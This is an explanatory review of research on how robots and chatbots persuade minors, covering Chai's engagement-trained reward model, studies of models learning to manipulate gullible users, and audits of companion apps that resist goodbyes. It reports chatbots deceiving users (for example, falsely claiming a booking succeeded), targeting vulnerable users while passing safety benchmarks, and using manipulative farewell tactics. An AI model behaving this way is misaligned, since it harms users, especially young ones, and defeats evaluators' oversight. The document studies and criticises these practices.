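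The researchers also varied how certain the robot appeared on four of the questions. When certain, it spoke faster, looked straight at the student and used phrases like "I'm convinced". When uncertain, it paused, tilted its head and admitted to being unsure. Students who had disagreed with the robot switched to its answer in 17 of 18 cases (94.4%) when it seemed certain, 19 of 23 (82.6%) when it was neutral and 10 of 14 (71.4%) when it seemed uncertain. These numbers are small, but the difference between certain and uncertain was significant after adjustment for student ability and question difficulty. The robot was right on all four questions and always used its neutral manner when it was wrong on others, so the experiment didn't test the more worrying case of a robot that is both confident and wrong.

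Students who used language models more were also more likely to accept the robot's wrong answers. The researchers take this as a sign that familiarity with AI can make people more susceptible to its errors. That may be true, but they compared 40 students on many characteristics, and some differences of this size would turn up by chance.

A robot doesn't seem to need much warmth to mislead a teenager. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) describes a geometry task in which a Furhat robot with a neutral voice and restrained expressions told 22 students, aged 16.5 on average, that one angle was four times another. It was actually twice as large, and the students had recently covered the theorem in class. Three accepted the error at once, 11 accepted it after a debate, and eight did not accept it. An experimenter in the room chose the robot's lines from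 a prepared set, using an interface hidden from the students. Neither experiment had a comparison group that read the same arguments as plain text, so the robot's physical presence may have added a lot or almost nothing. The adult experiments, in which factual claims accounted for much of the persuasion, suggest that the arguments mattered.

It is also unclear how many students were persuaded. In the circuit experiment, they rated how much the robot had changed their minds at 3.4 out of 5, which seems low given how often they changed their answers. Some may have done so because arguing with a robot was awkward, or because they assumed it had been given the right answers. Nobody tested them later to see which answer they still believed.

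### Children among robots

Younger children have gone along with robots even when the right answer was in plain view. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched another line, after they had heard other people's answers. Those people were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Children conform, adults resist*, with three small humanoid robots in place of Asch's helpers.

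The 43 children, aged 7 to 9, did the task either alone or with the robots. Those with the robots made significantly more mistakes than the others in the rounds where the robots were wrong, but not in the other rounds, so distraction alone can't explain the result. Among 60 adults, accuracy fell when a group of people gave wrong answers, but not when a group of robots did.

In those rounds of the experiment, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answer. This figure excludes the children's many right answers, so they conformed less than 74% of the time. Each round had two wrong lines, so about half of random mistakes would have matched the robots anyway. The experiment also had no comparison group of children with human peers, so the robots may have had less influence than three classmates would. The researchers add that children may have been deferring to the adult who brought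 the robots into the school.

Later work suggests that adults sometimes conform to robots too. *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Qin and colleagues in which adults tended to conform when there was only one robot. It also describes a study in which nearly half of participants aged 19 to 24 conformed to seven robots on a simulated video call, though less often as the session went on. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) found a similar effect with text chatbots, where adults changed their attitudes to healthy eating more when a second AI in the chat appeared to be persuaded. González-Oliveras and colleagues, who reviewed this literature for their geometry experiment, conclude that children under ten tend to conform to robots, that adults have resisted in many studies but not all, and that adolescents may fall in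 between.

Children's accounts of their own behaviour are less reliable than observation. In *Who will you imitate?*, a study of an imitation game at school, children said they had copied a robot more than the video recordings showed. The researchers suspect the children gave the answer they thought was right. A questionnaire about a chatbot's influence could have the same problem.

### Live conversations with language models

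Experiments from 2026 have begun to test minors with working language models, but mostly to study how minors handle the models' mistakes. In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), 12 children aged 8 to 10 played a biology game with an AI helper that gave a partly wrong suggestion. The helper was friendly and encouraging for some children, plain and tool-like for others, and switched between the two for the rest. In the 11 valid sessions, only one child accepted the suggestion. Friendliness did not stop any of the four children with the friendly helper from questioning it, but four children are too few to support a general claim. The game also encouraged doubt by offering "question" and "seek evidence" as choices next to "accept".

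In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), 116 French students aged roughly 13 to 15 solved science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question to ask it for each problem, and half of these questions left out important information. Students who had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail used 51.5% of the poor questions, compared with 66.7% among those who had not. After using a poor question, the workshop students were also about twice as likely to ask a follow-up (59.2% against 27.9%). The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and tested the students only two days after the workshop. The results suggest that a short lesson can make teenagers more careful with a chatbot designed to help them, but don't show whether it would protect them from one designed to sell them something.

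Other recent studies of minors are about trust. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) had 115 students aged 8 to 18 build chatbots and examined what they thought made one trustworthy. *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot* (Charles, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) asked adolescents how much they trusted a prototype that gives advice about online harms. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), many Chinese middle-school students blamed a chatbot's wrong answers on how they had used it. If that is common, a chatbot could make many errors before a teenager began to doubt it.

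No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned minors to a warm or a plain language-model chatbot and then measured whether they changed an opinion or acted on its advice. The circuit and geometry experiments come closest, but they used scripted robots and schoolwork with one right answer. Adults have taken part in large persuasion trials, including *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), which recruited 3,160 people. The claim that emotionally responsive AI is especially persuasive to minors is therefore inferred from separate findings that adolescents trust a warm chatbot somewhat more, that students often defer to a robot that argues with them, and that chatbots can persuade adults. The inference is reasonable, but no one has tested all of its steps in the same young people.

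### Why such trials are hard to run

This gap exists partly for ethical reasons. Research with minors normally needs a parent's consent and the child's agreement. Kim and colleagues and Clerc and colleagues obtained both. Persuasion experiments also often need some deception, because people who know how a chatbot is meant to influence them may behave differently. Vollmer and colleagues told the children they were taking an "eye test" and explained afterwards that the robots had been trying to trick them. The Swedish geometry students thought they were helping test how well a robot could collaborate, and learned the correct solution at the end.

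That kind of correction is simple when the false belief concerns a line or an angle, but takes more work when the subject matters to people. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), adults whom a chatbot had deceived then had a second conversation in which it corrected its false claims. If a chatbot misled a 13-year-old about friends, food or self-worth, researchers could not be sure that a correction would undo the harm. The adult trial in which an assistant secretly steered people towards withdrawal or self-blame would be very hard to justify with minors, even if the problems were imaginary, because a parent would have to agree in advance to software that tries to give their child bad advice.

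Privacy is another obstacle. Clerc and colleagues did not collect the students' conversations. This protected the students, but it meant nobody could examine what the chatbot had told them. In a study of emotional support, the conversations would be the main evidence. Teenagers might hold back if they thought a parent would read them, but researchers could hardly promise complete secrecy because they would have to act if someone wrote about self-harm.

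Trials with harmless aims are still possible. Researchers could randomly assign students to a relational or a transparent chatbot, have both chatbots recommend going to bed half an hour earlier, and check a week later which students had done it. But a cautious ethics committee might well exclude adolescents who are very anxious or have serious trouble at home, and based on Kim and colleagues' evidence, a warm chatbot may attract these adolescents most.

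## How Chai trained a chatbot to keep people talking

Companies often experiment on their own users, with far fewer obstacles than university researchers face, but they seldom publish the results. Chai Research, whose app offers characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction, is an exception. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company got people to talk to these characters for longer. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, an open model that is tiny by current standards, and Chai has since moved to its own models. The paper is still one of the few public accounts of the whole procedure.

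### From novels to a scored reply

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back more often, so they measure success by what users do. Their main measure is mean conversation length:

MCL = (1/|D|) × Σ |C|

Here D is a set of conversations, |D| is how many there are, and |C| is the number of messages the user sent in conversation C. For example, three conversations with 4, 6 and 20 user messages have a mean length of 10.

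Chai first fine-tuned GPT-J, which means training it further on a chosen kind of text. It used novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had made the chatbot bland. The next step was to label the chatbot's past replies as engaging or not. Paying people to do this is slow and expensive, so Chai took the labels from its users' behaviour. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. In a conversation of T turns, each consisting of a user message and a reply, the label for reply number i is

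y_i = 1 if T − i ≥ K, and otherwise 0

With K = 1, a reply is engaging if the user answers it at all. In a five-turn conversation, the first four replies therefore get a 1 and the fifth gets a 0. With K = 2, only the first three get a 1. (The formula printed in the paper puts one reply in both groups, but the definition in words is clear.)

Chai then trained a reward model on these labels. It was a small language model that read the recent conversation and a possible next reply, and estimated the probability that the reply would earn a 1:

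R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 | r_i, u_1 … u_i, r_1 … r_(i−1))

The u's are the user's messages and the r's are the chatbot's replies. In the live app, the chatbot wrote N different replies to each message, usually four, and the software sent the one with the highest score:

r_i = argmax R(r), for r in {r¹, r², …, r^N}

This is called best-of-N selection. It leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, and the user never sees the rejected replies.

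### "I should go to bed"

Suppose a teenager on such an app types "I should go to bed", and the chatbot writes four possible replies. Both they and their scores below are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Invented reply | Invented score |
|---|---|
| "Goodnight! Sleep well." | 0.12 |
| "Good idea, you've got school tomorrow." | 0.27 |
| "Okay. Will you tell me how the test goes?" | 0.45 |
| "Wait, I never told you what was behind the door." | 0.83 |

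The software sends the last reply, the cliffhanger. This can happen without anyone at the company intending to keep a teenager awake, and without the reward model representing sleep at all. In the training data, "Goodnight" will usually be labelled 0 because it was the last thing the chatbot wrote. A reply that helps someone stop therefore tends to get the same label as one so dull or offensive that the user left. If the teenager asks what was behind the door, the cliffhanger gets a 1 and can be used in the next round of training. Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain both models on new conversations in this way.

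Chai's system can only choose among the replies the chatbot writes, so the number of candidates matters. If one reply in ten would be a cliffhanger, four candidates include at least one about 34% of the time, and sixteen about 81% of the time. Chai found that choosing from sixteen candidates instead of four made conversations 13.6% longer. It stayed with four because of the computing cost and the added wait, as one extra second shortened conversations by 3%.

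Whether Chai's system delayed anyone's sleep can only be inferred. The paper covers how long people talked but doesn't examine what the winning replies said. A later audit of how companion apps respond to a goodbye included Chai's. Some evidence on what accompanies longer conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people's chats, mostly with GPT-4o. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

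A reward model trained on Chai's label could pick up a pattern like this and favour declarations of love. But the pattern is only a correlation, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to bring up romance. All 19 people had reported psychological harm from chatbots, and the four who gave their ages were between 30 and 55.

### What happened in the live app

Chai tested its reward models by randomly assigning users to a chatbot with or without one. The gain in conversation length rose steadily with more training data, reaching about 50% as the number of examples grew from 62,000 to 24 million. About 14 percentage points of that gain came from showing the reward model more of the conversation. The line Irvine and colleagues fitted to their results implies that data alone raised the gain from about 4% to 34%.

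The abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer, but the biggest gain from a reward model in the paper's tables is 51%. The paper reads like a draft, with an "X" in place of a few numbers, so the 51% figure is safer to rely on.

According to the abstract, the longer conversations also raised retention by more than 30%. The results are less clear-cut. In a 30-day test on new users, Chai compared three reward models with using none. One predicted whether the user would continue, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing "retry" to get a different one, and the third predicted both.

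| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on how many users returned a month later. Avoiding replies that users disliked improved retention about twice as much. Adding the prediction that users would continue may not have improved it further, because each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. A company that wants users to return next month therefore has some reason not to prolong every conversation. This is mildly reassuring, although returning every night for a month isn't necessarily better for a user than having one long conversation late at night.

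These are also relative gains. If 100 of every 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% gain raises that to 130. Irvine and colleagues don't give the actual share.

Their measure of length also leaves out the longest conversations. On 25 October 2022, the app recorded 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1%, or roughly 530, had more than 5,000. Because a few very large values can distort an average, the researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This makes sense statistically, but it removes the conversations that anyone worried about emotional dependence would want to look at first. Conversations also clustered at 70 messages, the daily limit for people who didn't pay, so some free users were evidently talking until the app stopped them.

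Users' ratings were less useful than their behavior for training the chatbot to keep people talking. Chai invited star ratings on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. Reward models trained on these ratings lengthened conversations by 10% at most.

The label doesn't record how the user felt afterwards, whether they slept, or how old they were. A 14-year-old's reply at two in the morning counts as much as an adult's at lunch. The paper reports no ages, so we can't tell how many of the users in these tests were minors or whether minors responded differently. Chai's terms set a minimum age, but in March 2026 Australia's eSafety Commissioner found that the company had not acted against users below it.

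### When only a few users are easy to exploit

Training the chatbot itself to give replies that users reward is a stronger method than Chai's selection. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to favour the kinds of replies that got a thumbs-up and avoid the others.

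In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use. When all of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, it learned to do so within a few rounds. More troublingly, when only 2% rewarded encouragement, and had background notes implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, it learned to encourage the harmful behaviour with them while still giving the other 98% proper advice. The effect also appeared with cues other than gullibility.

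Standard safety tests did not detect this behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it could also make the behaviour subtler. In a travel-booking setting, for example, the chatbot had learned to lie that a failed booking had gone through. When trained with the filter, it learned to talk people out of booking instead.

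However, the researchers set up some of their simulated users to reward harmful replies. The experiment shows what training can do with such users, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The simulated users gave thumbs-up ratings in very short exchanges, and none were described as children. When the researchers tried training over longer conversations, it became unstable and the harm didn't increase.

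This could still matter for minors, because teenagers mention homework, parents and falling out with friends, and a chatbot could pick up on these cues as easily as on a background note. The adolescents who preferred the warmer chatbot in Kim and colleagues' study had weaker family relationships on average, so the users most open to this kind of influence might be a minority even among teenagers. Nobody has shown a commercial chatbot learning to single out such users. To find out whether one does, safety testers would have to pose as lonely or dependent teenagers and compare the replies with those other users get, because an average over all users could hide the difference.

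Later work approaches the same incentive mathematically. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models an emotional support chatbot that wants users to engage and can tell them that they are in a bad state, truthfully or not. Let p be the share of users who really are, x the probability of being in a bad state at which a user decides to engage, and α the accuracy of users' own sense of how they are. The chatbot always tells those in a bad state so. It can also say the same to a fraction τ of those who are fine, but if it lies too often, users who feel fine stop believing it. The most it can get away with is

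τ = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x × (1 − α)/α

and the share of users who engage is p + (1 − p)τ. Suppose 30% are in a bad state and users engage once they think it at least as likely as not. If their own feelings are right 80% of the time, the chatbot can deceive about 11% of those who are fine, and 37.5% of all users engage. If their feelings are right only 60% of the time, it can deceive about 29%, and half of all users engage. People who are unsure of their own feelings are easier to deceive in this model. That might describe many 12-year-olds, though the formula has no term for age and a real chatbot need not behave like this ideal strategist.

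### What companies train for now

The closest recent counterpart to Chai's paper is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its stated goal is to improve engagement. In week-long tests on randomly chosen users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did better than the ones they replaced. The largest gains were 8.8% in "breadth", roughly the share of days on which people chatted, and 19.4% in "depth", the amount of use among those who chatted at all.

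One of Meta's training signals is almost the same as Chai's label. It predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, but Meta used it less directly. The main score came from a reward model trained on paid annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging. The "continue" prediction and a prediction of thumbs-up reactions only helped to rank candidate replies for the training data. Nie and colleagues decided against training the chatbot directly on such signals because it could learn to exploit their quirks. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the signal rewarded flattery. (OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic ChatGPT update in 2025.) The two signals can conflict here, since "have a good night" may get a thumbs-up but seldom gets another message.

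Nie and colleagues also describe safety checks, including automatic filters on messages and replies and adversarial testing before each release. Their published measures include wrongful refusals and a preachy tone, which they worked to reduce, but not users' wellbeing, and they report no results by age. Telling a 13-year-old to put the phone down could well count as preachy, though the paper gives no such example.

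Much less is known about other companies. Nie and colleagues describe the methods of Character.AI and Replika as opaque, and Moore and colleagues note that chatbot providers often say they don't optimise for time spent. Even if they don't, training a model on people's approval can produce sycophancy. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve users' wellbeing, warns that a model can learn to endorse a belief when it should only comfort the person who holds it.

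### Meta's rules for chats with children

Companies also write rules about which replies are acceptable, and staff and contractors apply them when they build and train a chatbot. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) made Meta's rules public. Reporters had reviewed an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to the text of the story in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

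Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He also acknowledged inconsistent enforcement. Meta declined to release the revised document. Senator Markey's office objected in a letter that Meta had changed the rules only once they were public, and that the rules repeatedly used examples involving children whom the company supposedly kept off its platforms.

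The rules gave people training Meta's chatbots written permission to accept romantic replies to children, which matters more when another part of the process rewards engagement. But the rules set limits on what a chatbot could say, and according to the document, permitted replies weren't necessarily ideal or even preferable. So they don't show that Meta trained its chatbots to be romantic with children.

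Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports on a filing in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. The filing alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to companion chatbots that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* quotes messages from March 2024 in which an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls and that managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Stone disputed this, saying the documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users.

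New Mexico later won at trial, where a jury found that Meta's platform had violated consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The general verdict doesn't settle what each message about chatbots meant. It is also unclear whether minors' conversations helped train Meta's characters. Nie and colleagues drew much of their training data from live use of apps open to teenagers. They describe filtering that data for privacy and safety but don't mention filtering it by age.

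## Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked to Chai's chatbot, but not how it responded when someone wanted to stop. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues have since studied those responses on Chai and five other apps, then tested their effects on adults.

Most people close a chatbot app without saying goodbye. In the records the researchers examined, between 11% and just under a quarter said an explicit goodbye, depending on the dataset. After long conversations, the share passed half on some apps, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). De Freitas told the Gazette that a goodbye gives the app "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave". A company that earns money from engagement would be tempted to intervene at that moment.

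### Twelve hundred farewells

For the audit, a simulated user exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times on each app, and two people separately judged whether each reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative. The two seldom disagreed, and the researchers excluded the replies on which they did.

The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. It was zero on Flourish, a mental health and wellness app. The usual headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. An early abstract gave 43%, and Tangermann's *Dark Pattern Trap* repeated that figure on the news site Futurism. The average of the four highest apps, without Chai, is also 43%, so the number may be left over from an earlier calculation,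 but this is a guess.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The percentages below are based on all 1,000 farewells on the five apps. They add up to slightly more than 37% because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Example | Share of farewells |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 12.8% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 7.9% |
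| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 7.4% |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 5.8% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 5.0% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user hadn't said it | 1.2% |

The most common tactic, a reply like "You're leaving already?", is also the mildest. About a quarter of farewells on these apps got something stronger. Some readers would not call the mildest tactic manipulation, since plenty of people say the same thing to a friend and mean nothing by it. These replies all came after four exchanges, so the tactics didn't depend on a long relationship.

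### Three more messages, or fourteen times as many

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults, aged 42 on average, talk for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a chatbot they had built on GPT-4 to resemble a companion app. Participants then had to choose one of three farewells in a pop-up, such as "I'm going to head off now". The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply, which either wished the participant a calm and peaceful day or used one of five tactics from the audit (they left out ignoring the goodbye). Participants could then press a prominent "End Conversation" button or keep talking for up to ten minutes. They received 17 cents for each extra minute but did not know this beforehand, so the money can't be why they stayed.

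| Jessie's reply | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 |

All five tactics kept people significantly longer than the neutral goodbye. The widely quoted claim that they increase engagement "up to 14 times" comes from the message counts in the last row, where Jessie said, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The count rose from 0.23 to 3.60, an increase of more than 14 times the starting figure, but that figure was close to zero because at least three-quarters of those who got a neutral goodbye sent nothing more. The strongest tactic added a little over three messages and 82 seconds.

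It was also one of the less common tactics in the audit. Weighted by how often the apps used each of the five tactics, the average effect was about 1.5 messages and 56 seconds. That's a real effect for a single sentence, but much smaller than the headline suggests.

Some of the extra messages might not be due to manipulation. "One more thing" invites an answer, whereas "Goodbye and take care" closes the conversation. No group received an innocent question, such as whether they had enjoyed the chat, so it is unclear how many extra messages came simply from leaving the conversation open. The participants also said goodbye because a pop-up told them to. They had set aside time for a paid study and had no reason to leave at that moment. A teenager with school in the morning does have a reason, and might be harder to keep in the conversation or might lose more by staying.

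### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they felt when reading Jessie's reply. The researchers ran a mediation analysis, which estimates whether a tactic raised a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer.

Curiosity helped explain the effect of "one more thing" on how many messages and words people sent and how long they stayed. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort and leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. When Jessie pleaded that she needed the user, curiosity worked in the opposite direction, and the researchers suggest that neediness put people off.

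These explanations are less secure than the effect itself. People were randomly assigned a reply, but their feelings about it were not assigned, and they rated those feelings after any extra conversation. A follow-up with 1,160 adults provides stronger evidence. Those told about "one more thing" rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 50 to 52 for those who got a neutral goodbye. Expected enjoyment was between 56 and 58 with or without the hook, so the hook didn't make continuing seem more fun, though it evidently didn't make it seem unpleasant either.

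Politeness may matter too, and the ratings didn't cover it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In 75% of them, participants repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were courteous about it, even though they knew that Jessie was an AI. One person who had been begged to stay replied, "You take care of yourself too". When Jessie "grabbed" participants by the arm, about a third objected, one by asking, "Are you threatening me?", but some still offered to come back later.

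In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), the sociologist Sherry Turkle makes a similar point about the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults became attached to it even though they knew it wasn't alive.

The finding that guilt played no role may not apply to people who have used a chatbot for months. De Freitas and colleagues expected little guilt in a single conversation, because guilt usually depends on closeness. For *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues interviewed people in romantic relationships with chatbots. One described a companion that kept saying things like "Don't abandon me". The user sometimes comforted it and sometimes pressed "regenerate" to get a different reply, but felt bad about regenerating because it seemed like ignoring what the companion had said. One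 interview can't establish how common this is, but it suggests that the 15-minute experiment may underestimate guilt.

The follow-up experiment also tested whether these tactics work better after a longer conversation. Half of the participants talked for five minutes and half for 15, and the length made no detectable difference. People apparently don't need to know a chatbot for long to be curious about a remark it withholds. But 15 minutes is very short compared with the relationships that worry parents, so the result doesn't rule out that months of use would strengthen appeals to guilt.

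### What it costs the company

A tactic that annoys people could lose a company more than it gains. To test this, the researchers showed 1,137 adults a short exchange on a fictional app, Companiona, and asked whether they would stop using it or criticise it to others. On a 100-point scale, intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral ending, 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after coercive restraint. After either tactic, people were also much more willing to criticise the app and more inclined to hold the company legally liable.

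After the fear-of-missing-out message, the intention to stop was 43, not significantly different from the neutral ending, and none of the other drawbacks for the company rose significantly. A company that ran these tests would have good reason to drop the pleading and keep the fear-of-missing-out message. Customer complaints are therefore unlikely to make companies remove the tactic that keeps people longest.

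De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. His own data are a little more encouraging, since participants rated the fear-of-missing-out message as more manipulative than the neutral one, though they didn't hold it against the company. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the research for a webinar, adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in a chat when they perceive an intention to manipulate. Teaching users to recognise such messages might therefore help, but it is unknown whether a 12-year-old would recognise them or care.

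### Designed, learned or copied from fiction

The audit can't show why the apps produced these replies. A developer might have instructed the chatbot to delay goodbyes. Training the model for engagement, as Chai did, could have had the same result without such an instruction. Or the model might have been imitating stories in which lovers beg each other to stay.

But Chai had the lowest rate of the five, which suggests that such training isn't the only cause. It could still be a contributing cause, because Chai has since changed its models, and De Freitas and colleagues reached the chatbot through a programming interface, which may not have selected replies in the same way as the app. Still, companies that have published nothing about such training had rates up to four times as high as Chai's.

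The characters' fictional roles probably explain some of the difference. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will tend to act like one. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) found that Linky, another companion app, has a category of "yandere" characters, a type associated with possessive and obsessive love. An adult who picks such a character may enjoy being told not to go. But the company behind the app still decides which characters to promote, whether they can stay in role when someone is trying to leave, and whether minors can talk to them.

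Flourish, a wellness app, gave no manipulative replies in 200 farewells, so its true rate is unlikely to be above about 1.5%. This shows that a chatbot can avoid manipulating users who say goodbye. However, Flourish's users may want something quite different from PolyBuzz's, so we can't infer from this result what a role-play app would lose by doing the same.

### Other apps and younger users

The audit has little independent support so far. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin examined five companion apps, of which only Replika was also in the Harvard audit. They told the chatbots they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Linky's chatbot asked, "Why would you do that?" Replika's asked what was making the user want to cancel their chats. Nomi's replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it valued their friendship and would miss the user deeply.

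These replies resemble the Harvard tactics, but the researchers sent only one message per app and didn't try to measure how often such replies occur. Leaving an app for good is also different from signing off for the night, and it is fairly ordinary to ask customers why they are cancelling. The researchers also found that all five apps nudged users to come back regularly, for instance by expressing worry after an absence, which is perhaps more relevant to daily use.

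No published experiment appears to have tested manipulative farewells on minors. De Freitas and colleagues name adolescents as a priority for future work because many use companion apps and may be more vulnerable to emotional influence. The nearest evidence is an example from Hiniker and colleagues, in which a user wrote to a romantic companion, "my curfew is 9…I don't want to get in trouble", and the chatbot answered, "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt."

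Their material included the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and conversations in which a researcher tested Character.AI personas. They don't say which study the curfew exchange came from. The exchange shows that a companion chatbot can argue against a limit someone else has set for a young person's safety, but not how often this happens or whether anyone stayed out late.

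*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses Reddit accounts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots. It describes the support that users valued and their distress when a companion's memory or availability changed. It recommends "ease of exit" as a design principle, meaning that users can pause, reset or end the relationship as well as leave a conversation. Someone upset by losing a companion may find it harder to dismiss a plea to stay than a stranger who met Jessie 15 minutes ago. The effect could therefore be larger in attached teenagers, but it could equally be smaller in teenagers who have heard the same plea every night for a month and learned to ignore it.

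### Where these tactics fit among dark patterns

*DarkBench* (2025), a test of dark patterns in language models, does not cover confirm-shaming, the practice of making people feel bad about declining something. The paper's stated reasons are that chatbots rarely used this kind of emotional manipulation and that it would be difficult to measure. The Harvard audit suggests that the first reason was too optimistic about companion apps, though it may have been fair for general assistants.

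A newer classification gives the practice a place. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, reviewed earlier lists of dark patterns for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, and picked out 37 that could apply to chatbots. They arranged them in five areas:

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Promising that a secret is safe when the company can read it |
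| Informationally misleading design | Making "keep chatting" more prominent than the way out |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Rewarding users for logging in every day |
| False social and emotional connection | Implying that a user who leaves is neglecting the chatbot |
| Incentivised and coercive monetisation | Sending a blurred "romantic" picture that only subscribers can open |

The list describes possible patterns, and the researchers did not measure how common each one is. They say they have no evidence that chatbot companies use some of them, such as advertising to users at moments of low self-esteem. They count a reply as a dark pattern because of its effect on the user, even if it emerged from training and nobody intended it, though they argue that differences between platforms often point to design choices. Under this definition, it matters less whether PolyBuzz's replies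 came from an instruction or from training text such as a romance novel.

Joshi and colleagues put the Harvard findings under "false social and emotional connection", together with confirm-shaming and chatbots that play on emotions. That category suits the pleading and the appeals to guilt, but the most effective tactic, the teaser, fits better with their engagement patterns, where they compare the teasers at the end of some ChatGPT answers ("If you want, I'll tell you what it is") to infinite scrolling. A teaser doesn't need a persona, a relationship or any show of feeling. If curiosity keeps people in the conversation, a homework assistant could use it as well as a virtual girlfriend could, and a rule limited to companion apps or to emotional appeals would miss it.

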